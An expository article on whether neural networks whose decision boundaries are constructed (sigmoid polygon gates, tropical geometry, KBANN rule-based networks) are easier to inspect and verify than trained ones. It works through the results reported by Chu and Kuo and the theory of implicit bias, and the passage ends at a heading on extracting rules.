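# Are neural networks with constructed decision boundaries easier to inspect and verify than trained ones?

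## Decision boundaries and the ways to set, inspect and verify them

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a photograph to "cat" or "dog", or a loan application to "will repay" or "will default". A neural network can compute such a function, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs before adding them up. Nearly all networks now in use got their weights from gradient descent, an algorithm that starts with random weights and makes many small corrections. The older method is for a person or a program to calculate the weights directly from a description of what the network should do. In 1969, people could design a multi-layer network by hand for a function they already knew, but they had no broadly effective algorithm for training one, according to the textbook chapter *Breaking Through*.

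Some researchers hold that calculating a network's weights, rather than training them, makes the network more transparent, because whoever calculated the weights knows what each one is for. If they are right, how the weights are set matters whenever someone has to check a network before relying on it.

### Hidden units as lines in the plane

Suppose each input is a point in the plane, with coordinates x₁ and x₂. A hidden unit, which sits between the network's input and output, multiplies the coordinates by its weights, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the total z through a fixed activation function. The points where z equals zero form a straight line, with positive z on one side and negative z on the other. With three coordinates, these points form a plane, and with more they form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it.

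Three activation functions matter here. The step function gives 1 where z is positive and 0 elsewhere. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is a smoothed step that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half on the line. A hidden unit with either function can serve as a gate, meaning that its output indicates which side of a hyperplane an input lies on. Multiplying a sigmoid gate's weights and bias by a sharpness κ makes the rise steeper. Chu (2026), in *From Dataset Spectral Geometry to Network Weights*, proves that at a distance of at least δ from the hyperplane, such a gate differs from a perfect step by at most e^(−κδ). With κ at 30, an input 0.2 away from the line gives an output within 0.0025 of 0 or 1. The third function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, gives max(0, z), which is zero on one side of the line and grows steadily on the other.

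*Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, describes a network for "exclusive or" (XOR) that is small enough to work through in one's head. The output should be 1 at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) of a square, and 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1). No single straight line separates the two pairs, but two ReLU units are enough. The first unit computes max(0, s) and the second computes max(0, s − 1), where s is the sum of the inputs, x₁ + x₂. The output is the first minus twice the second. Along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), it rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0.

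Thresholding the output at one half turns this into a classifier. Every point in the diagonal strip between s = 1/2 and s = 3/2 belongs to class 1, and every other point belongs to class 0. The two edges of the strip are the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one class to another. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Explain Neural Networks*, essentially define a boundary point as one that has inputs of both classes arbitrarily close to it.

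The two hidden units' lines are elsewhere, at s = 0 and s = 1, and form creases where the output's slope changes. These creases divide the input space into linear regions, and the network computes a single linear function in each. Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, label each region with a string of bits, one for each unit, showing whether that unit is on. With n units there are at most 2ⁿ strings, though many never occur. The XOR network has four possible strings but only three regions, because the second unit cannot be on while the first is off. In a deeper network, later layers subdivide the regions made by earlier layers. A later unit's crease is straight inside each of those earlier regions but can bend where it crosses into the next.

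A pair of step gates can also produce the same strip. One switches on above s = 1/2, the other switches on below s = 3/2, and the output is class 1 where both are on. The decision boundary is identical, but the hidden units compute different functions, and their lines now coincide with the boundary. So a complete map of the boundary shows what a classifier decides for every input, but not how the weights produce the decision. The same limitation applies whenever someone trains a constructed network.

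### How the weights get their values

Gradient descent reduces a loss, a number measuring how badly the network's outputs match the labels on a set of training examples. At each step the algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it. This requires a slope, and O'Reilly's *Appendix A. Exercise Solutions* explains that a step function is flat, whereas the sigmoid's slope is never zero. The descent begins from weights chosen at initialisation. The usual advice is to use small random values, and where the descent ends depends on them. The common Xavier scheme chooses the scale of these values to keep signals and gradients at a workable size, without using any information about the task. The training examples specify what the network should output but not what any hidden unit should do, which *Deep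 Feedforward Networks* gives as the reason for the word "hidden".

A prescribed boundary is a decision boundary that someone chose and wrote into the weights before any training. A constructed network gets its weights from a specification, a rule set or the geometry of the data, without gradient descent on the whole network. A trained network gets its weights from gradient descent, with a random start unless stated otherwise. People who write about construction can mean any of four situations, which differ in important ways.

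The simplest way to set a decision boundary is to set the network's weights and freeze them, as in the XOR network above. It is also possible to freeze only some of the weights. Chu calculates a hidden layer of sigmoid gates from labelled images and, in one protocol, freezes that layer and trains only the output layer. In a network with 2,428 hidden units that recognizes handwritten digits, this leaves 24,290 of about 1.93 million parameters trainable. Because training doesn't change the frozen gates, anything true of them beforehand remains true afterward.

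A constructed network can also be a starting point for gradient descent, which can then change every weight, as in Chu's other protocol. *From Universal Approximation Theorem to Tropical Geometry of Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (Chu and Kuo, 2025) likewise begins with a boundary that already matches a chosen shape and treats later training as optional refinement. Its phrase "interpretable, shape-driven initialization" describes the network before training. Whether the description still applies afterwards depends on how closely the trained decision boundary matches the prescribed one and whether each hidden unit still does its original job. A common measure of the boundary match is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together. Identical regions score 1, and a square shifted sideways by a tenth of its width scores about 0.82 against its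 old position. A high IoU does not establish that the hidden units have kept their jobs, as the two versions of the strip show.

Some guarantees come from a network's architecture. For example, a designer who wants an output that never falls when an input rises can store every weight as eᵛ and let gradient descent adjust v. Since eᵛ is always positive, and the sigmoid and ReLU never decrease, the output cannot fall, whatever the training data. This property holds at every step of training, but the designer has not prescribed the boundary, which training can move anywhere the constraint allows. Such an architecture is therefore poor evidence about a prescribed boundary that training can destroy.

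In the last situation, which is the ordinary one, training starts from random weights. This is the baseline for the other three, and a fair comparison requires both networks to have the same architecture. Chu trains a Xavier-initialised network of the same width beside each constructed one. Nobody assigned roles to the hidden units in the randomly initialised network, so an analyst has to discover any roles they have.

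### Inspection and verification

Inspection means working out from a network's weights and activations what it computes and why. Verification means proving that the network has a stated property for every input in a given set. Woods and colleagues make much the same distinction between explaining a network and formally verifying it. They argue that explanations remain useful even for a system guaranteed to be safe, because users may not trust a guarantee that comes only from a regulator.

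In the XOR network, a verifier might check whether every input within 0.2 of the corner (1, 0) in each coordinate is assigned to class 1. Inside this square, s runs from 0.6 to 1.4, which spans parts of two linear regions. The output is s in one region and 2 − s in the other, and in both it is at least 0.6, which is above the threshold. These two checks prove the result for all of the infinitely many inputs in the square, which a thousand correct answers on sampled points would not do. The proof doesn't depend on knowing what either unit is for. Verification is hard in general because larger networks can have enormous numbers of regions.

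Inspection is harder to define because people use "interpretable" to mean several things. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separates these meanings. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might pick out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Decomposability requires the inputs themselves to be meaningful, which rules out models built on anonymous or heavily engineered features. Lipton also warns that the explanation of a part can be fragile. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model includes indicators of old age or a weak immune system.

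(Lipton's third notion, algorithmic transparency, concerns the learning procedure: one can prove that fitting a linear model converges to a unique solution, and for deep networks there is no such assurance. A constructed network does well on this count almost by definition, because a known recipe takes the place of the search. It does not follow that anyone can read the product.)

Predicting a network's behaviour is a further skill. Someone who knows that the XOR network accepts a diagonal strip can predict its answers without remembering any of its weights. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey that tested this kind of prediction. It included multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and questions about how the formula behaves as one variable moves through an interval. The survey's designers classed these as tests of simulatability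 and decomposability, respectively. But prediction should be treated separately, because people could answer either kind of question correctly using a good summary of the whole formula.

A model can stay decomposable as it grows but become too large for a person to work through by hand. A network of ten thousand gates, each with an accurate label, is one example. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about rules, which may each be simple but too numerous for a person to reach the model's decision by thought alone.

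### The argument for construction

Universal approximation theorems state that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes, but they do not prescribe how to build the network for a desired region. Chu and Kuo think this "limits interpretability", and they give it as a reason to construct networks. Concluding from this that constructed networks are easier to inspect and verify takes three steps, each of which could fail separately.

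The first premise is that each weight in a constructed network has a known purpose. Dong and colleagues similarly call a model explainable if one can know the global effect of each parameter on the output. Their DecisionNet has a single hidden layer with parameters copied from the hyperplanes that make up another network's decision boundary, so each parameter has a geometric meaning. That other network was trained by gradient descent, so known meanings can evidently come from rewriting a trained network, without prescribing a boundary. DecisionNet still relies on the original network when an input produces a combination of signs that the training set did not cover. A geometric meaning may also be unhelpful. Knowing that a unit marks one side of a hyperplane in a space of 784 pixel values tells most readers very little.

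Where the premise does hold, we know what mechanism the network implements because someone built it that way. This rare ground truth lets anyone check whether an analyst's account of the network is right.

The second premise is that a unit's purpose survives any later training. This is trivially true if the weights are frozen. If they are free to change, there is no general reason to expect it, because the loss has no term for what a unit was meant to do. In the two-gate strip, for example, the gates could exchange lines during training, which would leave the boundary and the loss unchanged but make both labels in the builder's notes false. The lines could also drift while both gates keep their roles, in which case the notes would still be accurate but the boundary would not. Chu and Kuo write that training typically preserves the way their construction joins shapes together, but that bad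 centring or scaling of the output layer can make it less stable.

The third premise is that knowing what each unit is for makes a network easier to read or to prove things about. This is plausible for reading when the list of purposes is short or has a structure that a person can summarise. For proving, it depends on whether the proof uses the purpose. Chu's bound on a sigmoid gate does use it. Because the gate is meant to mark one side of a hyperplane, two lines of algebra cover every input beyond a given margin. A general-purpose verifier takes weights and a property as input, so a note about what a unit is for will not speed it up unless somebody turns the note into a lemma that the verifier can use.

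### The rival view

An opposing view is that readability depends on size, sparsity and constraints, regardless of where the weights came from. Lipton denies that linear models, rule-based systems or decision trees are intrinsically interpretable. A very high-dimensional linear model, an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree could be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network. Researchers who work with supposedly readable models often make the same assumption. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) fits all its decision trees to data. It limits the depth of the standard ones to keep them simulatable, and adds a method that searches for trees of provably minimal size.

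Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for a human to comprehend or kept secret by its owner. It puts deep networks in the first group because they are highly recursive. The definition does not depend on how the weights were set, so a constructed network with thousands of gates could be a black box even if it is well documented, while a trained network with two hidden units would not be one.

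The rival view, that small size makes a network easy to inspect, also has a weakness, because a small network can still be hard to understand. After presenting their XOR weights, Goodfellow et al. note that gradient descent would usually not find integer-valued solutions that are so easy to understand. A person can easily work through a trained two-unit network with weights like 0.83 and −1.47 on paper, and may still have no idea why it works. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which kind of inspection a person has in mind, since construction mainly helps with decomposability and small size mainly helps with simulatability. The two views conflict outright over a pair of networks with the same size, sparsity and accuracy, one calculated and one trained. The three premises together imply that the calculated network is easier to read or to prove things about, while the rival view implies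 that there should be little difference between them.

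## A shape in the plane written into a sigmoid network

The universal approximation theorem that George Cybenko proved in 1989 covers networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units. These networks compute sums of the form α₁σ(w₁·x + θ₁) + … + α_Nσ(w_N·x + θ_N). The theorem doesn't specify the weights, but Chu and Kuo calculate them for one kind of problem. Given a region of the plane, they construct a network that accepts points inside the region and rejects points outside it. They then train the network and measure the boundary again, so their experiments provide evidence on whether a prescribed boundary survives training.

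### One gate for each edge

The construction begins with a convex polygon, meaning one without dents. Each of its m edges lies on a straight line, and the polygon consists of the points on the inner side of all m lines. Two quantities describe a line: its outward normal u, which is an arrow of length 1 pointing directly away from the polygon, and an offset h, chosen so that the line is the set of points where u·x = h. For any point x, the quantity d = h − u·x is then the distance to the line, positive on the inner side and negative on the outer side. The gate for that edge is

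s(x) = σ(κ(h − u·x)),

which is an ordinary sigmoid unit with weights −κu and bias κh.

A sigmoid never quite reaches 0 or 1, so points near the line get an answer somewhere in between. To find how wide this uncertain band is, pick a tolerance η and call the gate undecided wherever its output lies between η and 1 − η. At the inner edge of the band, 1/(1 + e^(−κd)) = 1 − η. Rearranging gives e^(−κd) = η/(1 − η), and taking logarithms gives

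d = (1/κ) ln((1 − η)/η).

The sigmoid is symmetric, so the outer edge is equally far from the line, and this distance is the band's half-width. With κ at 30 and η at 0.01, it is about 0.15. Doubling κ halves the half-width, while reducing η to 0.001 increases it only to 0.23.

Chu and Kuo combine the gates by adding their outputs and accepting a point when the total is at least m − 1/2. If a point is well inside the polygon, every gate gives at least 1 − η, so the total is above the threshold as long as η is below 1/(2m). If a point is outside, at least one gate gives less than 1/2 and the others give less than 1 each, so the total is below the threshold.

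The argument for outside points works at any sharpness, so the network never accepts a point outside the polygon. Its only mistakes are rejecting points just inside the edge. The gates must be sharper when there are more of them, because the network rejects a point on the correct side of every line if each of the m gates falls short of 1 by slightly more than 1/(2m).

### The square from −1 to 1

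A square whose coordinates both run from −1 to 1 needs four gates. With κ = 30, two of them are σ(30(1 − x₁)) and σ(30(1 + x₁)), the other two have x₂ in place of x₁, and the threshold is 3.5.

At the midpoint of the right-hand edge, (1, 0), the first gate gives exactly 1/2 and the other three are within a trillionth of 1. The total is almost exactly 3.5, so the boundary passes through the midpoint, as intended. At the corner (1, 1), two gates give 1/2 and the total is only 3, so the network rejects the corner. At a point (t, t) on the diagonal near that corner, two gates are practically 1 and the other two are equal, so the boundary crosses the diagonal where 2σ(30(1 − t)) + 2 = 3.5, or σ(30(1 − t)) = 3/4. The sigmoid equals 3/4 when its input is ln 3, so 1 − t = (ln 3)/30 ≈ 0.037 and the crossing is near (0.963, 0.963).

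The prescribed shape is therefore a square with slightly rounded corners. By integration, the area missing at each corner is about 0.004, so the square loses about 0.4% of its area in total and the IoU is about 0.996. At κ = 300 the crossing would move out to about (0.996, 0.996) and the lost area would shrink a hundredfold.

### Discs, unions and other shapes

For a curved region, Chu and Kuo first draw a polygon around it. For a disc of radius r, they use m equally spaced tangent lines, and the polygon's corners stick out beyond the disc by an amount proportional to r/m². Doubling the number of gates therefore cuts this distance to a quarter. For an overall error of ε, the construction needs a number of gates proportional to 1/√ε and a sharpness proportional to 1/ε.

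Adding gates without sharpening them makes the shape less accurate. For a disc of radius 0.8 with κ = 30, 16 gates and a threshold of 15.5 give a computed boundary radius of about 0.778 and an IoU of about 0.945. With 32 gates and a threshold of 31.5, the radius falls to about 0.748 and the IoU to about 0.87, because more gates have their uncertain bands near each point of the edge and their shortfalls add up.

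Regions made of several convex pieces need a second hidden layer. For each piece, the network calculates a centred score J, the sum of that piece's gates minus (m − 1/2), which is positive well inside the piece and negative outside it. A second sigmoid, σ(λJ), maps J to a number near 1 or 0, and the network accepts a point when these numbers sum to at least 1/2 across the pieces. The network therefore computes a soft AND over the edges of each piece, followed by a soft OR over the pieces.

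Any other closed, bounded region can be handled by covering it with finitely many discs, replacing each disc with a polygon and joining the polygons with the OR. Chu and Kuo prove that, for large enough κ and λ, the accepted region comes as close to the target as one likes. Errors occur only in thin bands, with widths proportional to 1/κ around the lines and to 1/λ around the edges of the pieces. (With two hidden layers, the network is no longer the single sum in Cybenko's theorem, although they describe it as keeping that format.)

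In one remark, they propose a different threshold for unions, half the number of gates in the smallest piece, and argue that no outside point can reach it. The square is a counterexample. It has four gates, so the threshold is 2, but the outputs of the two gates for opposite edges always add up to more than 1. Every point in the plane therefore scores above 2, and the network would accept all of them. The theorems use m − 1/2 and don't depend on this remark.

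### The tropical view of a boundary

Chu and Kuo's idea of specifying the boundary first comes from tropical geometry, a branch of mathematics that replaces addition with taking the maximum and multiplication with ordinary addition. In this arithmetic, a polynomial is the largest of several linear functions. Its graph is made of flat pieces that meet at creases, and the set of creases is called a tropical hypersurface.

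In *Tropical Geometry of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Naitzat and Lim (2018) proved that a ReLU network with integer weights computes the difference f − g of two tropical polynomials. Requiring integers loses little generality, since fractions can approximate any weights and multiplying through by a common denominator clears the fractions. They also showed that if the network switches class where its output equals c, the decision boundary lies within the creases of a third function, the larger of f and g + c.

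We can check this by hand on the XOR network. Its output is max(0, s) − 2 max(0, s − 1), where s is the sum of the inputs, so f = max(0, s) and g = max(0, 2s − 2), with c = 1/2. The larger of f and g + 1/2 equals 1/2 for s ≤ 1/2, s for 1/2 ≤ s ≤ 3/2, and 2s − 3/2 for s ≥ 3/2. Its creases are at s = 1/2 and s = 3/2, the two edges of the accepted strip.

In Chu and Kuo's version, the boundary lies within the creases of f and g themselves. This is wrong, because in the XOR network those creases are at s = 0 and s = 1, and neither is on the boundary.

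Their tropical description of the polygon contains another slip. They define it as the set where the largest of the terms h − u·x is at least 0. A point meets this condition if it is on the inner side of just one line, so the set is a union of half-planes. For the square, this union is the whole plane, because 1 − x₁ and 1 + x₁ add up to 2 and cannot both be negative. The polygon is the set where the smallest term is at least 0. The slip affects the interpretation but not the network, whose gates and count are correct because a point must satisfy every constraint to reach m − 1/2.

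Zhang, Naitzat and Lim state that their tropical framework does not cover sigmoid activations, and Chu and Kuo describe their use of the framework as a guiding analogy. The tropical theorems therefore do not certify anything about the trained sigmoid network.

### What training did to the discs

The main experiments use two targets, a disc of radius 0.8 and a union of two such discs, in a window running from −2 to 2 in each coordinate. Chu and Kuo drew 12,000 training points and 3,000 test points uniformly from the window. They trained networks with 16 or 32 hidden units for 80 epochs (passes through the training set) using Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Each network started from either the geometric construction with κ = 30 or one of four standard random initialisations, including Xavier.

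Besides IoU, they report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label (0 or 1). A lower score is better. One measure can improve while the other worsens, because IoU depends only on whether each probability is above or below 0.5, whereas the Brier score also depends on how far it is from the true label.

| Target | Hidden units | IoU of constructed start, before → after | Brier score of constructed start, before → after | Final IoU of the four random starts |
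|---|---|---|---|---|
| One disc | 16 | 0.9954 → 0.9634 | 0.0216 → 0.0066 | 0.9548 to 0.9794 |
| One disc | 32 | 0.9814 → 0.9874 | 0.0193 → 0.0026 | 0.9760 to 0.9874 |
| Two discs | 16 | 0.7395 → 0.9496 | 0.0659 → 0.0102 | 0.9573 to 0.9795 |
| Two discs | 32 | 0.7757 → 0.9751 | 0.0601 → 0.0066 | 0.9719 to 0.9870 |

Before training, the constructed start has a far higher IoU than the random starts, none of which exceeds 0.23. This advantage is gone after training. On one disc, the constructed start finishes fourth of five with 16 units and ties for first with 32. On two discs, it finishes last with 16 units and fourth with 32. The differences are small, and the table gives one figure per setting with no spread over repeated runs, so another random seed could easily change the order. It is safer to conclude that 80 epochs were enough for the random starts to catch up.

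The initial boundary for two discs is a poor match at 0.74, although Chu and Kuo describe it as faithful. Even the square shifted by a tenth of its width scores 0.82. For one disc, the reported 0.9954 is higher than the construction should give. Sixteen gates with the stated sharpness and threshold should score about 0.945, and even infinitely sharp gates would only reproduce the 16-sided polygon, which scores 0.987. The output layer in the experiment was probably centred or scaled differently from the formula.

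They also tried a swiss roll, a spiral band that is far from convex. An algorithm selected at most 120 points from the band, spread as far apart as possible, and placed a disc of radius 1.5 at each, with 24 gates per disc and so up to 2,880 gates in total. The network started with an IoU of 0.6477 and reached 0.9845 after 67 epochs, while its Brier score fell from 0.1615 to 0.0060. A mediocre start is expected because discs centred inside a band extend past its edges. The gates were also soft, with κ = 8 and λ = 6, whereas the proof that the union works requires a λ of about 25 for 120 discs. The trained network fits the band well, but training did not preserve the prescribed boundary, which was never very close to the target.

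### Why a good boundary moved

For the single disc with 16 units, training made a nearly correct boundary worse. The gradient on a gate partly explains why.

Let p be the network's predicted probability for a training point, y its label (1 inside, 0 outside) and a the weight from the gate to the output. The training loss is the binary cross-entropy, which is −ln p for a point inside and −ln(1 − p) for a point outside. Its slope with respect to the input of the final sigmoid is p − y. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to the gate's offset h is

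(p − y) · a · κ s(1 − s).

The factor s(1 − s) is 1/4 on the gate's line. With κ = 30, it falls to 0.045 at a distance of 0.1 and to about 0.0000003 at a distance of 0.5. A training point half a unit from the line therefore has about a millionth of the influence of a point on the line. In practice, only points in the uncertain band determine the position of a constructed gate.

The bands are much wider in a random start. Under Xavier initialisation with 16 units, a gate's weight vector has a length below 1, so its band at η = 0.01 has a half-width of more than 4.6 and covers the whole window. Every example can therefore move every gate from the first step. This may be why random starts recovered so well on two discs, where the constructed start had steep gates and a boundary that needed a lot of repair.

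However, a small gradient doesn't guarantee a small movement, because Adam divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. Each update is therefore usually about as large as the learning rate, here 0.003. Eighty epochs in batches of 512 make about 1,920 updates, which could change a bias by nearly 6 if they all had the same sign. The stored bias is κh, so the line would move by about 0.19, nearly a quarter of the disc's radius. Real movements are presumably much smaller because the gradient changes sign, but a shift of a few hundredths is easily possible.

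Changing the network can also lower the loss for reasons that have little to do with the boundary's position. Even deep inside the polygon, the centred score J cannot exceed 1/2. If the network passes J to its final sigmoid without scaling it up, it classifies such a point correctly but gives it a probability of at most σ(1/2), or 0.62, which is much too low. The disc covers about an eighth of the window, so these low probabilities alone would contribute about 0.018 to the Brier score, most of the 0.0216 that Chu and Kuo report. Training can remove nearly all of this error by increasing the output weights, but it changes the gates at the same time.

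A small error in the boundary barely changes the loss. An IoU of 0.9634 corresponds to an edge misplaced by about 0.015 if the error is uniform, which affects roughly 55 of the 12,000 training points. Those points are close to the boundary, so their predicted probabilities are near one half and each adds only moderately to the average loss. Better probabilities for thousands of other points can easily offset that increase.

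This explanation fits the numbers, but Chu and Kuo did not test it directly. Training only the output layer, with the gates frozen, would show how much of the improvement in the Brier score is possible without moving any line.

### What happens to a single line

For a classifier with one line, theory gives a much more definite answer about whether the starting position matters. A set of examples is linearly separable if a straight line can separate all the examples of one class from all those of the other. Usually many lines can do this, and the maximum-margin line is the one farthest from its nearest example.

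Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss turns a linear classifier towards the maximum-margin boundary from any starting point, given a small enough step size. The logistic loss is the same cross-entropy written for a linear classifier. After t steps, the weight vector is

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

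where ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets.

This happens because the loss on a correctly classified example never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing. As they grow, the loss on each example shrinks exponentially with its distance from the boundary, and soon only the nearest examples noticeably affect the gradient. Each update then adds a combination of those examples to the weights. The starting weights remain in the sum, but the sum grows without limit, so their effect on its direction goes to zero.

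This happens very slowly. The distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks like 1/ln t, where t is the number of training steps, so halving the distance requires about squaring the number of steps. A prescribed line could therefore remain visible for any realistic length of training, even though it eventually disappears under the theorem. Soudry and colleagues note that with a squared loss, the final solution can depend on the starting point.

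Training can end near the prescribed line even if the result doesn't depend on the starting weights. If the prescribed line produced the labels and the examples are dense, every separating line has to fit into the narrow gap between the classes, so the maximum-margin line will be close to the prescribed one. The theorem is a bigger problem when someone prescribed the line for reasons that the data don't reflect, such as a safety limit in a region with few examples.

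This result does not apply to the disc, because several of its conditions fail. No straight line separates a disc from its surroundings. The outputs of the gates might be linearly separable, and Soudry and colleagues say that their result applies to a last layer whose inputs stay fixed. But Chu and Kuo trained the gates along with the output. The extension to a hidden layer covers ReLU networks in which only one layer is trained and the units have stopped switching on and off. A bias term is also a problem, because treating it as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1 maximizes the margin in the enlarged space, which can produce a different line from maximizing it in the original space.

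Much of the later theory for deep networks assumes homogeneity, meaning that multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by some power of that constant. A sigmoid gate is not homogeneous, because doubling its weights makes it steeper without doubling its output. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends margin results to networks that are nearly homogeneous. Even where these results apply, a large margin in terms of the weights does not correspond in any simple way to a particular boundary in the plane.

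The optimiser also affects which solution training reaches. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam leads a linear classifier to a different maximum-margin solution, in which the size of the weight vector is measured by its largest entry instead of its Euclidean length. According to *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026), Adam reaches the Euclidean solution if its stability constant, a small number that prevents division by zero, is held at a fixed positive value. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that processing one example at a time can also change the direction, in some cases back to the Euclidean one. The discs were trained with Adam in batches of 512, for which none of these theorems gives a definite prediction.

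### Too many facets in higher dimensions

Everything so far has been in the plane, where a polygon with a few dozen edges is a good substitute for a disc. In d dimensions, the disc becomes a ball, the polygon becomes a polytope, and each flat face, or facet, needs a gate. Chu and Kuo give the number of facets per ball as proportional to

(r/ε)^((d−1)/2),

where r is the radius and ε is the largest permitted distance between the two surfaces. For a ratio r/ε of 100 and ignoring constant factors, this comes to 10 gates in two dimensions, 100 in three and 10⁹ in ten. For an image of 784 pixels it would be about 10⁷⁸³.

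A better arrangement of the facets won't help much. In *Optimal Area-Sensitive Bounds for Polytope Approximation*, Arya, da Fonseca and Mount (2023) trace the bound to a 1974 result by Dudley and note that it is optimal for balls, up to constants that depend on the dimension. They obtain better bounds for thin shapes, so a long, flat region may need far fewer gates than the balls that cover it.

*Approximating the Euclidean Ball by Polytopes* (Gorodzha, Hoehner and Kur, 2026) shows that the number of facets still grows exponentially with dimension when the error is measured by volume instead of distance. This holds even though a volume measure such as IoU is less strict, since it ignores a few protruding corners if they have little volume. If the mismatched volume may be up to 10% of the ball's, which gives an IoU of about 0.9, the paper's lower bound works out to about 600 facets in ten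 dimensions and about 10²⁵ in a hundred. A polytope described by its corners can need far fewer of them, because the number of corners grows exponentially only in the square root of the dimension. But each gate represents a facet, so the construction cannot take advantage of this slower growth.

Chu's later network for images avoids the problem by not trying to fit a region closely. For each class, a standard decomposition finds the directions in which the training images vary most around their average. Each direction gets two gates, which mark the range within two standard deviations of the average. Handwritten digits need about 121 directions per class, for a total of 2,428 gates. The class score is the average of the gates' outputs instead of the AND that gave the polygon its shape, so an image can violate some of the constraints and still belong to the class.

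Without any training, this network classifies 87.4% of the digits correctly. Full training brings it to 98.1%, practically the same as the 98.0% from a Xavier start, though it reaches 97% in about 6 epochs instead of 10. With the gates frozen and only the output layer trained, the network reaches 97.2% with constructed gates and 89.6% with random ones, so gates with assigned roles can be useful even when frozen. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the same comparison gives 44.8% and 35.4%, and full training reaches 52.9%. Freezing the constructed gates to keep their roles intact therefore lowers accuracy, relative to full training, by 0.9 percentage points on the digits and 8.1 on the photographs.

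Chu also tested which part of the construction matters. In a version with a randomly initialised output layer, the frozen gates score 97.0% on digits. Replacing their chosen directions with random ones, while still centring the gates on each class, lowers accuracy to 94.6%. About two-thirds of the advantage over random gates remains even when the directions have no particular meaning. High accuracy with constructed gates is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on the meanings their designer intended.

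### Readable before training, unknown afterwards

Before training, the planar network is easy to read. Dividing by 30 shows that a gate with weights (−30, 0) and bias 30 has its line at x₁ = 1 and accepts points to the left. The same arithmetic recovers a line from any sigmoid unit in the plane, including one with random weights, but the construction also supplies the rule for combining the lines. Every gate has the same weight in the sum, and a threshold of m − 1/2 requires all m gates to be satisfied.

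Training can change this rule as well as the lines. If the output weights of the square's four gates became 3, 1, 0.4 and −1, a count of satisfied constraints would no longer describe what the network does, even if no line had moved. A simple check would be to compare each line's angle and position before and after training, and see whether the output weights are still roughly equal.

Chu and Kuo report neither comparison, nor any other distance between the starting and trained weights. They say training typically preserves the way the shapes join together, but they report no measurement of the units' roles to support this. A final IoU of 0.96 or 0.98 is not evidence that the roles survived, because the random starts reached similar scores with no assigned roles. Chu and Kuo call the method interpretable, but they evaluate only its predictions, using the Brier score, IoU, cross-entropy and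 AUC, a ranking score. They did not ask anyone to read a network or predict its answers, before or after training. Chu's image experiments likewise measure accuracy and training speed, and freezing the gates preserves their positions without making 2,428 of them readable.

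## Networks built from logical rules and decision trees

Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik, at the University of Wisconsin, built networks from written rules and tried to read them after training, which nobody did with Chu and Kuo's sigmoid gates three decades later. They developed their system, KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks), between 1990 and 1994. One program translates a set of if-then rules into a network, gradient descent corrects the network using labelled examples, and another program extracts the corrected rules.

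Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, write that extracting rules from an arbitrary network is "extremely difficult". They expected it to be somewhat easier with their own networks because of those networks' "initial comprehensibility". This is an early version of the claim that constructed networks are easier to inspect, and they tested it on networks that had already been trained.

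### Turning rules into weights

In KBANN, which Towell and Shavlik describe in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, each conclusion in the rules gets a sigmoid unit, and each condition gets a link into that unit. The link has a weight of 4 if the condition must be true and −4 if it must be false. The unit subtracts its bias from the weighted sum, so the bias acts as a threshold.

When a rule joins its conditions with AND, the threshold is 4(P − 1/2), where P is the number of conditions that must be true. For the rule "A if B, C and D are true and E is false", the threshold is 10. An input that satisfies the rule produces a sum of 12, which is 2 above the threshold, so A's output is σ(2), or about 0.88. If D is false, or if E is true, the sum falls to 8 and the output to σ(−2), or about 0.12.

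The threshold for an OR is always 2. The unit for "A if B, C, D or E is true" outputs 0.12 when all four are false, 0.88 when one is true, and values closer to 1 as more become true.

Two rules can share a conclusion, such as "A if 1, 2 and 3" and "A if 4, 5, 6 and 7". A single unit cannot represent both rules, because any threshold low enough to accept each rule's full set of conditions would also accept a mixture such as 1, 3, 4 and 7. KBANN therefore uses a separate AND unit for each rule and connects these units to an OR unit.

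Before training, the network should give the same answers as the rules. With weights of 4, this can fail in a chain of rules, because a true conclusion contributes 0.88 to the next unit instead of 1. If a rule has five conditions and each is the conclusion of another rule, the sum can be as low as 17.6 against a threshold of 18, and the unit then outputs about 0.41. Weights of 8 would fix this example, but a steeper sigmoid also produces smaller gradients for training.

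The program then adds links with weights near zero from each layer to the next, so training can use features the rules left out. Training uses the cross-entropy loss because the more common squared error barely corrects a unit whose output starts near 0 when it should be 1, or near 1 when it should be 0.

### Reading the rules back out

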